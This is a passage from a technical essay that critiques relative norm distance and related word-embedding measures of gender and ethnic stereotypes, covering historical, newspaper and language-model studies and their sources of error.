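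The method can't show that the women's movement caused the change. A matrix of nine decades has only eight places for a break, and something important happened to women in America near most of them. The movement lasted through much of the 1960s and 1970s, so a break on either side of the 1960s, or between the 1970s and 1980s, would have seemed to confirm its influence. The contraceptive pill, the growth of paid work and the expansion of universities came at about the same time. The movement may well have changed how people wrote about women, and historians have good evidence that it changed the language in other ways. The matrix shows only that the associations of adjectives changed at roughly the time of the movement.

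The 1965 immigration law fits less well, because about half of the 1960s text is older than the law. If immigration drove the change, the clearest break should come between the 1960s and the 1970s, because many more immigrants had arrived by the 1970s, but the p-value for that transition is 0.30.

The researchers also acknowledge that published text may not reflect popular attitudes, especially in 1910, and that immigration changes a group's size as well as its reputation. When a group grows, writers mention its members in more ordinary settings, so its surnames appear near more ordinary words. "Barbaric" could then drop down the list even if nobody who held the old stereotype gave it up.

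### Did society change, or just the collection of texts?

Trends can also appear because the mix of texts changes. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, showed that this is a serious problem for the books Google scanned, which came mostly from university libraries. The collection contains roughly one copy of each book, so an obscure report counts as much as a bestseller of the same length. The share of scientific and medical writing also grows over the twentieth century.

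The simplest evidence is that "Figure" with a capital letter, as in the caption of a diagram, became more common than "figure" in the English collection in the 1960s. This change isn't good evidence that Americans had become more interested in diagrams. Of the four English collections Pechenick and colleagues examined, only the second version of English Fiction largely escaped the problem. They conclude that the problem casts doubt on most of the cultural claims researchers had drawn from Google Books.

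This objection doesn't apply directly to the stereotype study, because its decade embeddings were trained only on COHA, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. COHA's compilers keep a balance between genres such as fiction and newspapers, so the increase in scientific papers can't explain the results.

A weaker version of the objection still applies, because balancing the genres doesn't keep the contents of each genre the same, and COHA doesn't weight texts by how many people read them. If its fiction moved from romances to thrillers, or its magazines from housekeeping to politics, the words that appear near "she" would change even if every writer's views stayed the same. Repeating the analysis within one genre at a time would help, since a change in society should show up in more than one genre.

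Random error can also look like change. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, showed this with English fiction from Google Books. They shuffled short passages from the whole century so that each fake "decade" drew equally on all the real ones, and no word's meaning could have changed between them. They then trained embeddings, aligned them by rotation and measured how far each word had moved. Every word still seemed to have changed somewhat, though less than in the real data. Rarer words moved more, and the correlation between a word's frequency and its movement was −0.75 in both the real and the shuffled text. This pattern, which other researchers had proposed as a law of language change, was mostly a product of the method.

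Dubossarsky and colleagues compared each word with itself across decades. Relative norm distance never does this, so their numbers don't apply to it, but their control experiment can be reused. Shuffling COHA as they did and rebuilding the matrix would show how low the correlations fall, and how often the test finds a "break", when nothing has changed. I would expect the two blocks for adjectives to remain, because noise alone should affect all the decades in much the same way, but the break for Hispanic names might not.

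### Dutch and Kenyan newspapers

Two later studies of newspapers show how much the results depend on the choice of text. Wevers (2019), in *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990*, trained a separate embedding for each decade of six national newspapers. Like relative norm distance, the score is a difference between distances to an average vector for men and one for women, though Wevers added popular first names to the group words. The neutral words included about 12,500 job titles.

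Across all the newspapers combined, job titles moved towards women by 0.05 standard deviations per decade, while women's share of employment rose from 27.5% to almost 35%. The direction matches the American result, but the change is tiny. A separate list of words about working moved slightly towards men. In all six newspapers, words about money moved towards men and words about sexuality moved towards women.

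The combined trends are weak partly because the newspapers moved in opposite directions. In the liberal *NRC Handelsblad*, 92% of the word categories moved towards men, while in the Protestant *Trouw* and the social-democratic *Het Vrije Volk*, 72% moved towards women. Wevers sees a growing split between liberal newspapers and religious or left-wing ones. If that's right, the national trend could go in either direction depending on the mix of newspapers, and the same could be true of the texts in COHA.

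The split may only reflect a shift in the embedding's zero point, perhaps because the words for men or women became more scattered. In the *NRC*, words about anger, leisure, social life and work all started roughly 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations toward the women's side, though these topics have little in common. When nearly every list starts on one side and then moves the same way, such a shift is likely.

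In *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years*, Pair, Vicas and colleagues (2021) studied Kenya's *Daily Nation* from 1998 to 2019. James Zou, who coauthored the 2018 study, was among them. They averaged the vectors of the gender words from the 2018 lists, as that study did, but measured cosine similarity instead of distance. Words for leaders, such as "minister" and "governor", moved closer to the words for women as women gained seats in parliament. The r² was 0.80 for embeddings that each covered three years, but that's only seven data points, and any two series that both rise over time will have a high correlation. With 22 single-year embeddings, the r² was 0.54.

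Surveys of Kenyans over part of the same period showed the opposite trend, with a growing share of both men and women strongly agreeing that men make better political leaders. Pair and colleagues conclude that their embeddings reflected actual political representation but not people's attitudes. They suggest that the newspaper may not represent the public's views.

This shows that a score can move towards women while opinion moves against them, which matters for the American findings. "Minister" will get closer to "she" if more ministers are women, whatever readers think of them. The same could be true of "intelligent" and "logical" in American text after 1960. More women became lawyers, professors and scientists, so writers had more reason to describe women that way. In the Kenyan newspaper, however, the lists of words for competence and intelligence showed no significant trend for the general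 gender words. A historian would need surveys from the same years to tell a change in belief from a change in who appears in the text, and there aren't any for most of the century.

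## How does it compare with other measures of association?

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score the associations in an embedding, and these often give different results for the same vectors, partly because they measure different things. But some of the published disagreements probably come from the lengths of the vectors rather than from stereotypes.

### The main alternatives

In these formulas, x is a neutral word's vector, and v1 and v2 are the group vectors for men and women. A positive result means a lean towards women, except in the last row, where the score has no direction.

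| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm distance | ‖x − v1‖ − ‖x − v2‖, averaged over one neutral list | Whether the list lies nearer to one group than to the other |
| WEAT effect size | (average s on list A − average s on list B) ÷ standard deviation of s over both lists | Whether list A leans further towards women than a contrasting list B |
| Projection | cos(x, g), where g is the direction from men's words to women's words | How closely a word's vector points along the gender direction |
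| Relational inner product (RIPA) | x · b, where b is the gender direction with length one | How far a word lies along the gender direction, keeping its original length |
| Relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) | Σ pᵢ ln(n pᵢ), where pᵢ is one group's share of the negative predictions and n is the number of groups | How unevenly a classifier rates the groups' names as negative |

In the WEAT formula, s is a word's average cosine similarity to the women's words minus its average cosine similarity to the men's words. This is the cosine version of relative norm distance, so WEAT divides the difference between two such scores by their spread.

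For single words with vectors of length one, the first four measures usually give similar rankings. In the earlier two-number example, "nurse" has a relative norm distance of +0.84, an s of +0.41 and a projection of +0.48.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used projection to rank occupations along the line from "he" to "she" in the Google News embedding. The most female were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most male were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". To score a whole list, they averaged the absolute values of the cosines so that male and female associations wouldn't cancel out.

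Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed RIPA as a replacement for WEAT. They find the gender direction by taking the differences between paired vectors, such as man–woman and boy–girl, and finding the direction that best fits them all. Unlike Garg and colleagues, they don't scale the vectors to length one, because they think the lengths carry information. For example, a word might appear equally often near "man" and "woman" and have a dot product of 2 with both. If its vector has length 2 and the vectors for "man" and "woman" have lengths 4 and 5, scaling turns the dot products into cosines of 0.25 and 0.20, which makes the word seem to lean towards men.

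If a word2vec embedding fitted its text perfectly, a word's RIPA score for the pair man–woman would be proportional to the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is to appear near one than near the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to compare the associations in Wikipedia's text with those in an embedding trained on it. Positive scores indicate an association with women. The score for "nurse" rose from +0.19 in the text to +1.05 in the embedding, and the score for "housekeeper" from +0.13 to +0.93. The average strength of the association rose from 0.25 to 0.45 over 68 gender-stereotyped words, but hardly changed over 200 randomly chosen words (0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding).

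The comparison depends on two constants the team had to estimate, but a wrong constant would have inflated the associations for random words too. So the embedding probably exaggerates stereotyped associations relative to plain counts. This also affects relative norm distance, since it uses the same kind of vectors.

*A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (Sweeney and Najafian, 2019) instead computes its measure, RNSB, by training a simple classifier to tell positive words from negative ones by their vectors, then applying it to words like "Mexican" and "Scottish", which should be neither. If the classifier gives two such words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 of being negative, their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25. The score is then 0.13, whereas equal shares would give zero.

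The score depends only on the shares, so probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 would also give 0.13. An embedding that made every nationality look equally bad would score zero. For national origins, Sweeney and Najafian report scores of 0.62 for a GloVe embedding, 0.19 for Google News and 0.01 for ConceptNet, an embedding that also draws on a database of facts about words.

### One neutral list or two

Relative norm distance needs only one neutral list, while WEAT needs two that contrast, such as words for science and words for the arts. This makes relative norm distance easier to use for occupations, because a list of 76 jobs has no natural opposite.

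But the second list makes the uncertain position of zero matter much less, because any offset that shifts all words in the same direction cancels out when WEAT subtracts one list's average from the other's. However, a WEAT result can't show which side of zero either list is on. If science words have an average s of −0.04 and arts words −0.01, WEAT associates the arts with women, although both lists lean towards men.

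A researcher with two contrasting word lists can calculate relative norm distance for each and report both scores and their difference. The difference is about as robust to an offset as WEAT is.

### Scale and significance

The maximum relative norm distance is the distance between the two group vectors, so the measure's range varies from one embedding to another. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2024), in *The SAME Score*, argue that a measure used to compare embeddings should have the same possible range in each one. Their measure divides the difference in average cosine by the distance between the group vectors, which limits it to between −1 and 1. For "nurse" in the two-number example, this gives 0.41/0.85, or 0.48, the same as the projection.

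They also want a score of zero to mean that every word is equally similar to all the groups. Relative norm distance fails this requirement because it has an offset and because words that lean in opposite directions cancel out. They avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute values, but then the result doesn't show which group the list leans towards.

WEAT's effect size has a fixed scale, from −2 to 2 for lists of equal length, but it's easy to misread. The formula divides by the spread of the scores, so the effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and a tiny difference in association can produce a large value. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that with one word on each list, the effect size is always 2 or −2. When they compared "dog" with "cat", using "womanly" and "manly" as the group words, the effect size was 2 even though the difference in association was only 0.001.

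WEAT also has a significance test, which shuffles the words between the two neutral lists many times and counts how often the shuffled lists differ more than the real ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that this test can give contradictory results. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the group words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when the group words were "man" and "woman", with a p-value of 0 both times.

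This example is a little unfair to WEAT. There are only two ways to divide two words between two lists, and the formula counts only differences strictly larger than the real one, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. With eight words on each list there are 12,870 ways, and the test is much more sensible. Their other objection applies to lists of any length. An association based on three sentences is less reliable than one based on 3,000, but a test that uses only the vectors can't account for this because the embedding doesn't record how many sentences there were.

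Relative norm distance has no such test, but it's easy to build one by shuffling the 40 gender words between the men's and women's lists and recalculating the score each time. A significant result would show that the lean depends on how the words divide by gender, but not that a different set of gender words would give the same answer. As *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out about WEAT, a test like this can support the claim that an embedding contains a stereotype, but a negative result can't prove that it doesn't.

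### Do the measures agree?

In the paper that introduced the WEFE software, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020) ranked seven public embeddings from least to most biased. They used 25 pairs of neutral word lists, seven for gender and nine each for ethnicity and religion. Relative norm distance takes one neutral list at a time, so they split each pair for that measure. They then averaged the absolute values of the scores for each embedding.

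They found that the measures gave similar rankings for gender but much less similar ones for ethnicity and religion. Their published rankings give these rank correlations between relative norm distance and the other measures:

| | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| WEAT effect size | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| RNSB | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With only seven embeddings, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so even the agreement with WEAT on gender could be due to chance. Badilla and colleagues suggest that the measures agree better on gender because researchers designed most of them with gender in mind.

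Relative norm distance ranks the seven embeddings in the same order for gender and ethnicity, and for religion it only swaps two neighbours. It seems to be responding to some general property of each embedding, such as the length of its vectors. Another possible explanation is that an embedding with strong gender associations also has strong associations of every other kind, but this doesn't fit WEAT's rankings for gender and religion, which have a correlation of −0.21.

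### A suspicious drop after debiasing

Two of the seven embeddings make this easier to investigate. One is the original Google News embedding, and the other is a version from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove gender stereotypes. Their method removes the gender direction from neutral words, so it should have little effect on ethnicity or religion. These are the scores before and after:

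| | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0.90 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 1.04 → 1.05 |
| WEAT effect size | 0.82 → 0.08 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Relative norm distance | 0.08 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 0.20 → 0.03 |
| RNSB | 0.14 → 0.03 | 0.12 → 0.05 | 0.31 → 0.17 |

WEAT behaves as expected, but relative norm distance falls by about 80% for ethnicity and 85% for religion, as if removing gender had also removed most of the other associations. Badilla and colleagues write that the two versions differ considerably less for ethnicity and religion than for gender. This is true of the two WEAT measures, but relative norm distance drops about twice as much for religion (0.17) as for gender (0.08).

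My best guess is that the vectors have different lengths. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled the Google News vectors to length one before working on them, while the original download isn't scaled. Scaling them down would shrink the distances and remove any offset due to unequal lengths, so the drop could differ between topics. Scaling wouldn't affect cosine similarity, which would explain why WEAT barely changed.

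RNSB fits this explanation too. Its classifier penalizes large weights, so shorter vectors keep its predictions closer to 50% and make the groups' shares more equal. Of the four measures, only the two that depend on vector length fell.

This is still only a hypothesis, because the study doesn't report whether Badilla and colleagues scaled the vectors first. If they did, the drop needs another explanation. WEFE doesn't scale them by default, and anyone could settle the question by scaling both embeddings and running the comparison again. (Whether this kind of debiasing really removes gender associations, or only hides them from these measures, is a separate question.)

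### Word vectors from language models

Firmer evidence shows that vector length can ruin a comparison. Relative norm distance doesn't apply directly to language models, because a word's vector changes with its context. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) worked around this by using language models to create one fixed vector per word. For each word, they ran about 20 Wikipedia sentences containing it through a model such as BERT or GPT-2, then averaged the vectors it produced for the word.

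They then scored a long list of professions with several measures, including the distance and cosine forms of relative norm distance. They averaged the absolute values of the words' scores, so the results show how strongly the words lean but not in which direction. The list includes words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress", "businessman" and "dad".

These are some of their gender results with the word lists of Garg and colleagues:

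| Source of the vectors | Distance form | Cosine form | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 0.157 | 0.068 | 0.216 |
| GloVe | 0.357 | 0.073 | 0.156 |
| BERT (base) | 0.287 | 0.025 | 0.316 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.855 |
| GPT-2 (medium) | 2.324 | 0.003 | 0.902 |

GPT-2's vectors are about 15 times as biased as word2vec's when measured by distance, but the least biased of the study's 11 sets of vectors when measured by cosine. Across all 11 sets, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.19, although distance and cosine are supposed to give two versions of the same score. With a different list of gender words, GPT-2's distance score rises to 40.1, while its cosine score is still only 0.014.

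Bommasani and colleagues did not scale their vectors at first, and they warn that the distance scores are therefore not comparable. When they did scale them, the relative results matched those for cosine. Garg and colleagues were right that choosing distance or cosine makes little difference to rankings, but only because they had scaled their vectors first.

The last column comes from a measure that Bommasani and colleagues adapted from work by Manzini and others, and its ranking is almost the reverse of the cosine ranking (a correlation of −0.90). I think they overstate the problem when they conclude that existing measures are "dramatically inconsistent", because the adapted formula averages a profession's similarity to all the group words and never subtracts one group from the other. A profession with a cosine of 0.9 to both men's and women's words would score 0.9, even though it leans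 toward neither. A high score mainly shows that all the vectors point in similar directions, which tends to make the differences between cosines tiny.

This also means that GPT-2's low cosine score is poor evidence that it has few gender associations. Dividing the score by the distance between the group vectors, as Schröder and colleagues do, would make the comparison fairer.

The scores also varied between layers of the same model, and the pattern depended on the measure. For BERT, the distance form's scores were highest near the first and last layers, while the cosine form's scores were nearly constant. Two sizes of BERT trained on the same text gave clearly different patterns, so the associations depend on more than the training text.

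### People with more than one identity

All of these measures treat gender, ethnicity and religion separately, but stereotypes of Black women aren't just stereotypes of Black people combined with stereotypes of women. *WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021) is a visual tool that extends relative norm distance to combined groups. It uses the cosine form of the measure to score each word on gender, race, religion, age and wealth. It can then convert each score into a percentile among the words that lean the same way. A word counts as associated with a combined group, such as Black Muslim men, if the word leans strongly towards every group in the combination.

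In the Google News embedding, the words associated with Black Muslim men included "gun", "assassination" and "thugs". Those for White Christian women included "romantic", "nuns" and "virgin", and those for poor women included "eviction" and "brothels".

These lists are striking, but the tool would produce a list for any combination. Ghai and colleagues chose words in the top quarter on each side of each scale. If half of all words fall on each side, one word in eight qualifies on one scale, and one in 512 qualifies on three unrelated scales. The tool covers 50,000 words, so about 100 would qualify for each three-part group by chance. The violent words for Black Muslim men are probably not due to chance alone, because so many of them share a theme. The lists should still be compared with lists for random groups, but the published evaluation consisted of interviews with five experts about how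 useful the tool was.

Ghai and colleagues acknowledge that their tool would miss the association between hair weaves and Black women, because hair weaves aren't strongly associated with Black people or with women in general. Stereotypes that apply only to a combined group are arguably the main reason to study combined groups, and this method can't find them.

Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation*, represent combined groups by adding the vectors for a gender word and a race word, or by joining them end to end. They then try to remove stereotypes about how warm and how competent each group is. Like WordBias, adding the vectors cannot capture associations specific to the combination, because a word's dot product with the combined vector is the sum of its dot products with the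 gender word and the race word.

The study's two tests check whether words keep similar neighbours and whether analogies still work. It doesn't use relative norm distance or any other score to measure how much bias remains, so its finding that the method "largely keeps the overall semantic landscape intact" is about the embedding's usefulness. Kocadag and colleagues note that there is still no agreed measure of bias against combined groups in fixed embeddings.

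A more direct approach is to use words that refer to the combined group. First names such as Lakisha and Tanisha are common mainly among Black women, so their vectors can reflect how people write about Black women in particular. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) included 92 WEAT-style tests of language models, 21 of them for combined identities. Relative norm distance would work the same way with names as the group words. Separating the effects of race and gender would require comparing Black women with at least two groups, White women and Black men.

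### Which measure to use

Relative norm distance is a good choice for measuring associations with ethnic surnames over time. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that RIPA requires matched pairs, and there is no sensible way to pair Chen with Harris or Garcia with Nelson. WEAT would need a second list of neutral words, and the choice of that list would affect every result.

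WEAT is better than relative norm distance for a claim that is itself a contrast, such as that text associates women with family and men with careers. Reports should give WEAT's effect size alongside the difference in mean association before it is divided by the standard deviation, so readers can see whether a clean separation is also a large one.

RIPA suits questions about single words and gender, especially if the researcher has the original text and wants to know whether an association comes from the text or from the training. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect RIPA to give almost the same result for king–queen as for man–woman, but that requires the pairs to have nearly the same difference vector. Zhang and colleagues found that the directions of different pairs often differ a lot, so it's still worth trying several pairs.

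RNSB is the natural choice for comparing many nationalities or religions at once to see whether an embedding associates some of them with negative sentiment. It can't show whether the embedding associates a group with farming or physics.

To compare different embeddings, I would use the version by Schröder and colleagues, because its range doesn't depend on how far apart the group vectors are. If I used relative norm distance instead, I would at least scale the vectors first.

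## What can distort the score?

A group's score can change for reasons unrelated to how people write about that group. Its words may be rarer than the other group's, its word list may be shorter, or there may be too little text to estimate its vectors well. Most experiments on these errors used cosine measures instead of relative norm distance, so it takes some algebra to see how far their results apply here. In one case, the same error shifts the two kinds of score in opposite directions.

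### Word frequency

English text mentions men more often than women. In the English Wikipedia of April 2021, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. This difference shouldn't affect whether "carpenter" scores as closer to men than to women, because the score is meant to compare the contexts in which words appear, not how often they appear.

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that a word's frequency can distort its gender bias score. They scored each of 222,144 words by its average cosine similarity to eight words for women minus its average similarity to eight words for men. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, frequent words leaned towards men. With GloVe, rare words also leaned towards women.

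Frequent words' lean towards men could have been a real pattern, so the team shuffled all the words of Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the result. They did this five times and averaged the scores. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its associations. Words that occur more than about 10,000 times still leaned strongly towards men, although nothing in the shuffled text connects them with men.

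The distortion comes from how the vectors are trained. In shuffled text, two very common words both appear near a broad random mix of other words, so they get similar vectors, while rare words appear near only a few random words. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) found that the two directions in which the vectors vary most are closely related to word frequency, in both real and shuffled text. The effect appeared in all 78 combinations of training method and settings they tried.

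They also changed the frequency of a single word by deleting random sentences containing "he" until it appeared only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. This left "she" almost as common as before. Because the deletions were random, the typical context of "he" stayed the same. With GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned further towards women than "hostess" did. With word2vec, only frequent words changed much. They got similar results for "african" against "european" and "rich" against "poor".

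Both studies used the cosine version of relative norm distance. The formula for the distance version includes the cosine version, so the same distortion should affect both. However, the distance version also depends on how scattered each list is. In word2vec embeddings of shuffled text, rare words have more scattered vectors than common ones. If the women's words are rarer, and therefore more scattered, every neutral word will seem closer to them. This shifts all the scores towards women, while the cosine part shifts frequent words towards men. Neither study measured the net effect on relative norm distance. Valentini and colleagues found that Euclidean distances between pairs of words depend on frequency, but they probably hadn't scaled the vectors to length one.

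The risk varies between the embeddings that Garg and colleagues used. In Google News, the large shift towards men affects only the 100 most common words, which don't include occupations. In a public GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and news agency text, roughly the 3,200 most common words lean towards men and less common words lean towards women. Many occupations are among the less common words. This may explain the otherwise hard-to-believe result that jobs split evenly between men and women leaned towards women in the Wikipedia embedding.

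The *New York Times* embeddings also come from GloVe. Words for Islam and many words about terrorism presumably became more common in the newspaper after September 2001. Their higher frequency could account for some of the increase in their association.

Word frequency could also distort the long-term trend for women. Valentini and colleagues cite a study by Twenge and others that found the use of male and female pronouns in American books reflected women's status between 1900 and 2008. If "she" became more common relative to "he" while women were entering more jobs, frequent occupation words could have moved towards women even if writers described those occupations as before.

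One remedy is to choose group words with similar frequencies, but this is hard with 20 words per list, and English has no common substitute for "she". Another is to duplicate some of the documents before training, so that both lists become equally frequent. A third is to go back to counting, and compare how likely a word is to appear near women's words and near men's words. In the shuffled text, this measure had no clear relationship with frequency, though it leaned slightly towards men throughout. But it counts only direct neighbours, so phrases like "male nurse" would skew the result.

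### Rare names

Frequency matters even more for ethnic groups, because a small minority's names are usually rarer. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) showed how this difference in frequency can produce a convincing but false result.

They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They first trained a word2vec embedding on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each one. For each area, they used WEAT to measure how much closer White names were than Black names to pleasant words as opposed to unpleasant ones. They compared the results with five measures of racial attitudes or segregation:

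| Measure | Correlation with WEAT | With standard controls | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (reaction times) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

(The last two columns are standardized regression coefficients. The standard controls include poverty, education and population.)

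All the figures in the first two columns are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Three of the correlations also went in an unexpected direction. For example, areas with more racial resentment had scores that were less anti-Black.

Word frequency can distort the score. Embeddings tend to put rare words near other rare words, and people use negative words less often than positive ones, so rare names end up near negative words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so the score looks more hostile regardless of what people write about Black people.

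van Loon and colleagues say that name frequency explains every one of the correlations. This is fair for most of them, but the coefficient for segregation is the same size as with the standard controls. It lost its significance without getting any smaller. The study also doesn't show that hostility was absent from the tweets, only that WEAT added no detectable information about these five measures beyond how common the names were.

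WEAT's second list of neutral words did not protect against this error, because the error affected the unpleasant words, which are rarer, more than the pleasant ones. Relative norm distance has only one neutral list, so it is at least as vulnerable to it.

This casts some doubt on the decline in the association between Asian surnames and words for outsiders. "Barbaric" and "monstrous" are fairly rare words. If Asian surnames were rare in American text in 1910 and became more common as immigration grew, they would have moved away from rare words of every kind. Garg and colleagues set a minimum frequency for their surnames but didn't match the White and Asian names by frequency. However, the decline was interrupted during the Second World War, when Chinese names were probably more common than usual in American text. This counts against the explanation, because frequency alone would predict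 a faster decline in those years.

A simple check would be to score words that are about as rare as the outsider words but have nothing to do with people, such as names of tools or minerals. If these words also moved away from the Asian surnames, frequency would be the likely cause.

### Errors in the group vectors

A group vector is an estimate, and its errors make distances too large on average. *Measuring distances in high dimensional spaces*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Political Analysis*, gives an example with the word "immigration". Suppose Democrats and Republicans in Congress use the word identically, and its true vector is (0, 1) for both. If a small sample of speeches puts the Democrats' vector at (−0.1, 1.2), the measured distance is 0.22 instead of zero. An error in any other direction would also have increased the distance, so these errors don't average out.

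For squared distances, the size of the problem is known exactly:

average measured squared distance = true squared distance + V

Here V is the variance of the error in the difference between the two vectors, added up over all their numbers.

Green, Hobbs and colleagues demonstrate this with a short simulation in the supporting information for that paper. They generate 500 random vectors of two numbers each and randomly assign about 90% to one group and 10% to the other, so the true distance between the groups is zero. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average squared distance is 0.27. This matches the formula, because the two numbers have variances of 10 and 2, so V is (10 + 2)(1/450 + 1/50), or 0.27. When they subtract an estimate of V each time, the average is zero.

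With two groups of 250, V would be 0.10. The unequal groups therefore look almost three times as different as the equal ones, although neither pair differs. More data shrinks both numbers but leaves their ratio unchanged. This is a problem for anyone comparing a majority–minority difference with a difference between men and women.

### Does subtracting two distances cancel the error?

Relative norm distance subtracts one distance from another, so some of the error cancels. An error in the neutral word's vector adds the same amount to both squared distances. If the errors in the group vectors have variances V1 and V2, the difference between the squared distances is wrong by V1 − V2 on average, which is zero if both group vectors are equally uncertain. Dividing V1 − V2 by the sum of the two distances, which is a little over 2, gives the approximate effect on the score.

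V, the sampling variance of a list's average vector, doesn't cancel between the two lists if one is shorter. Suppose any two words on the same list have a cosine of 0.4, and a neutral word has an average cosine of 0.15 with each list. If we treat the lists as samples from a larger pool of possible group words, V is 0.6 divided by the number of words. That is 0.03 for 20 words and 0.06 for ten. A women's list of ten words would then be further from every neutral word than a men's list of 20, and the score would be too low by about 0.014.

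Noise in the individual word vectors has a different effect, because Garg and colleagues scale every vector to length one. Random noise turns the words on a list in different directions, which makes the list more scattered and so brings its average closer to most words. Suppose that noise turns each of the women's vectors until it has a cosine of only 0.9 with its true direction, while the men's vectors are exact. For a neutral word that is truly equally similar to both lists, the results are:

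| Women's list | Distance score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 exact vectors | 0 | 0 |
| 10 exact vectors | −0.014 | 0 |
| 20 noisy vectors | +0.020 | −0.015 |

The noise makes the word lean towards women when the score uses distance and towards men when it uses cosine. The calculation is simplified, since real errors aren't purely random, but it shows that the rule "noise increases distance" can't be applied directly to vectors scaled to length one. If the two versions of the score disagree about a group with rare names, noise is one possible reason.

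A researcher can correct for lists of unequal length by estimating V from how much the words vary, subtracting it from each squared distance and taking the square roots. Green and colleagues warn that square roots of corrected distances behave strangely near zero, but this shouldn't matter here because neutral words are usually about 1 from the group vectors. The correction doesn't undo the effect of noise on a list's average direction and length. The only real remedy is more text, or dropping group words that are too rare.

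The correction matters more for the distance between the men's and women's vectors, because that distance is small and errors in the two vectors add up. Matched lists help a little, since errors that "brother" and "sister" share don't increase the distance between them.

### Would the same text give the same score twice?

Most training programs start from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different embeddings. The choice of documents can also change the score, since any collection is only a sample of what people wrote.

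*Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) separated these effects. Antoniak and Mimno used six collections of documents, including sports articles from *The New York Times*, posts from Reddit and the opinions of two federal appeals courts. For each collection and each of four training methods, they trained 50 embeddings on identical text, 50 with the documents in random order, and 50 on the same number of documents drawn at random with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all.

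The results depended heavily on which documents were included, but little on their order. In seven embeddings trained on resampled Ninth Circuit opinions, no word was among the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in all seven. One list included "viability" and "abortion", which suggests that the judges mostly discussed abortion. Another included "incarceration" and "visit", which suggests that they discussed prisons. Smaller collections and longer documents made the results less stable. A word that hardly appears elsewhere, such as a defendant's name, can appear dozens of times in one long document.

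Antoniak and Mimno measured cosine similarities between single words, a harsher test than averaging over 20 group words and dozens of occupations. But their point about long documents also applies to surnames in fiction. If a 1910s novel has a cruel character called Chen, the name may appear hundreds of times near words for cruelty, and that one book could noticeably affect the "Asian" vector.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested gender scores specifically, using words including the 76 occupations and 230 adjectives from the 2018 study. They trained 32 embeddings with different random starts for each of three collections and two training methods. One of their three measures was the difference in cosine similarity, averaged over 23 pairs of gender words, but they didn't test relative norm distance.

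Agreement between runs was reassuringly high, above 0.6 for most words on a scale where 1 is perfect. With word2vec on Wikipedia articles, only 0.01% of the 10,000 common words tested scored below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the whole vocabulary. Singular pairs such as boy–girl gave more consistent results than plural pairs such as boys–girls, and eight of the 20 words on each of Garg and colleagues' gender lists are plurals. Each text collection had at least 137 million words, so the findings may not hold for smaller ones.

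Du and colleagues were more worried about the three measures, which they say "fail to agree with one another". But the measures' scores for the same words had correlations between 0.84 and 0.92, so they mostly ranked words alike. The statistic behind the claim also counts differences in scale as disagreement.

Durrheim and colleagues conclude from their review that embeddings give "valid and reliable estimates of bias". Du and colleagues' results support the claim of reliability, at least for common words and large collections, but they didn't test validity. Retraining reveals random errors, but it doesn't reveal systematic ones such as the lean of frequent words towards men, which would appear in all 32 runs.

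A public embedding still contains random errors, because its vectors come from a single training run. If one decade's embedding happened to turn out badly, every study that uses it will have the same errors for that decade.

### What the 2018 error bands leave out

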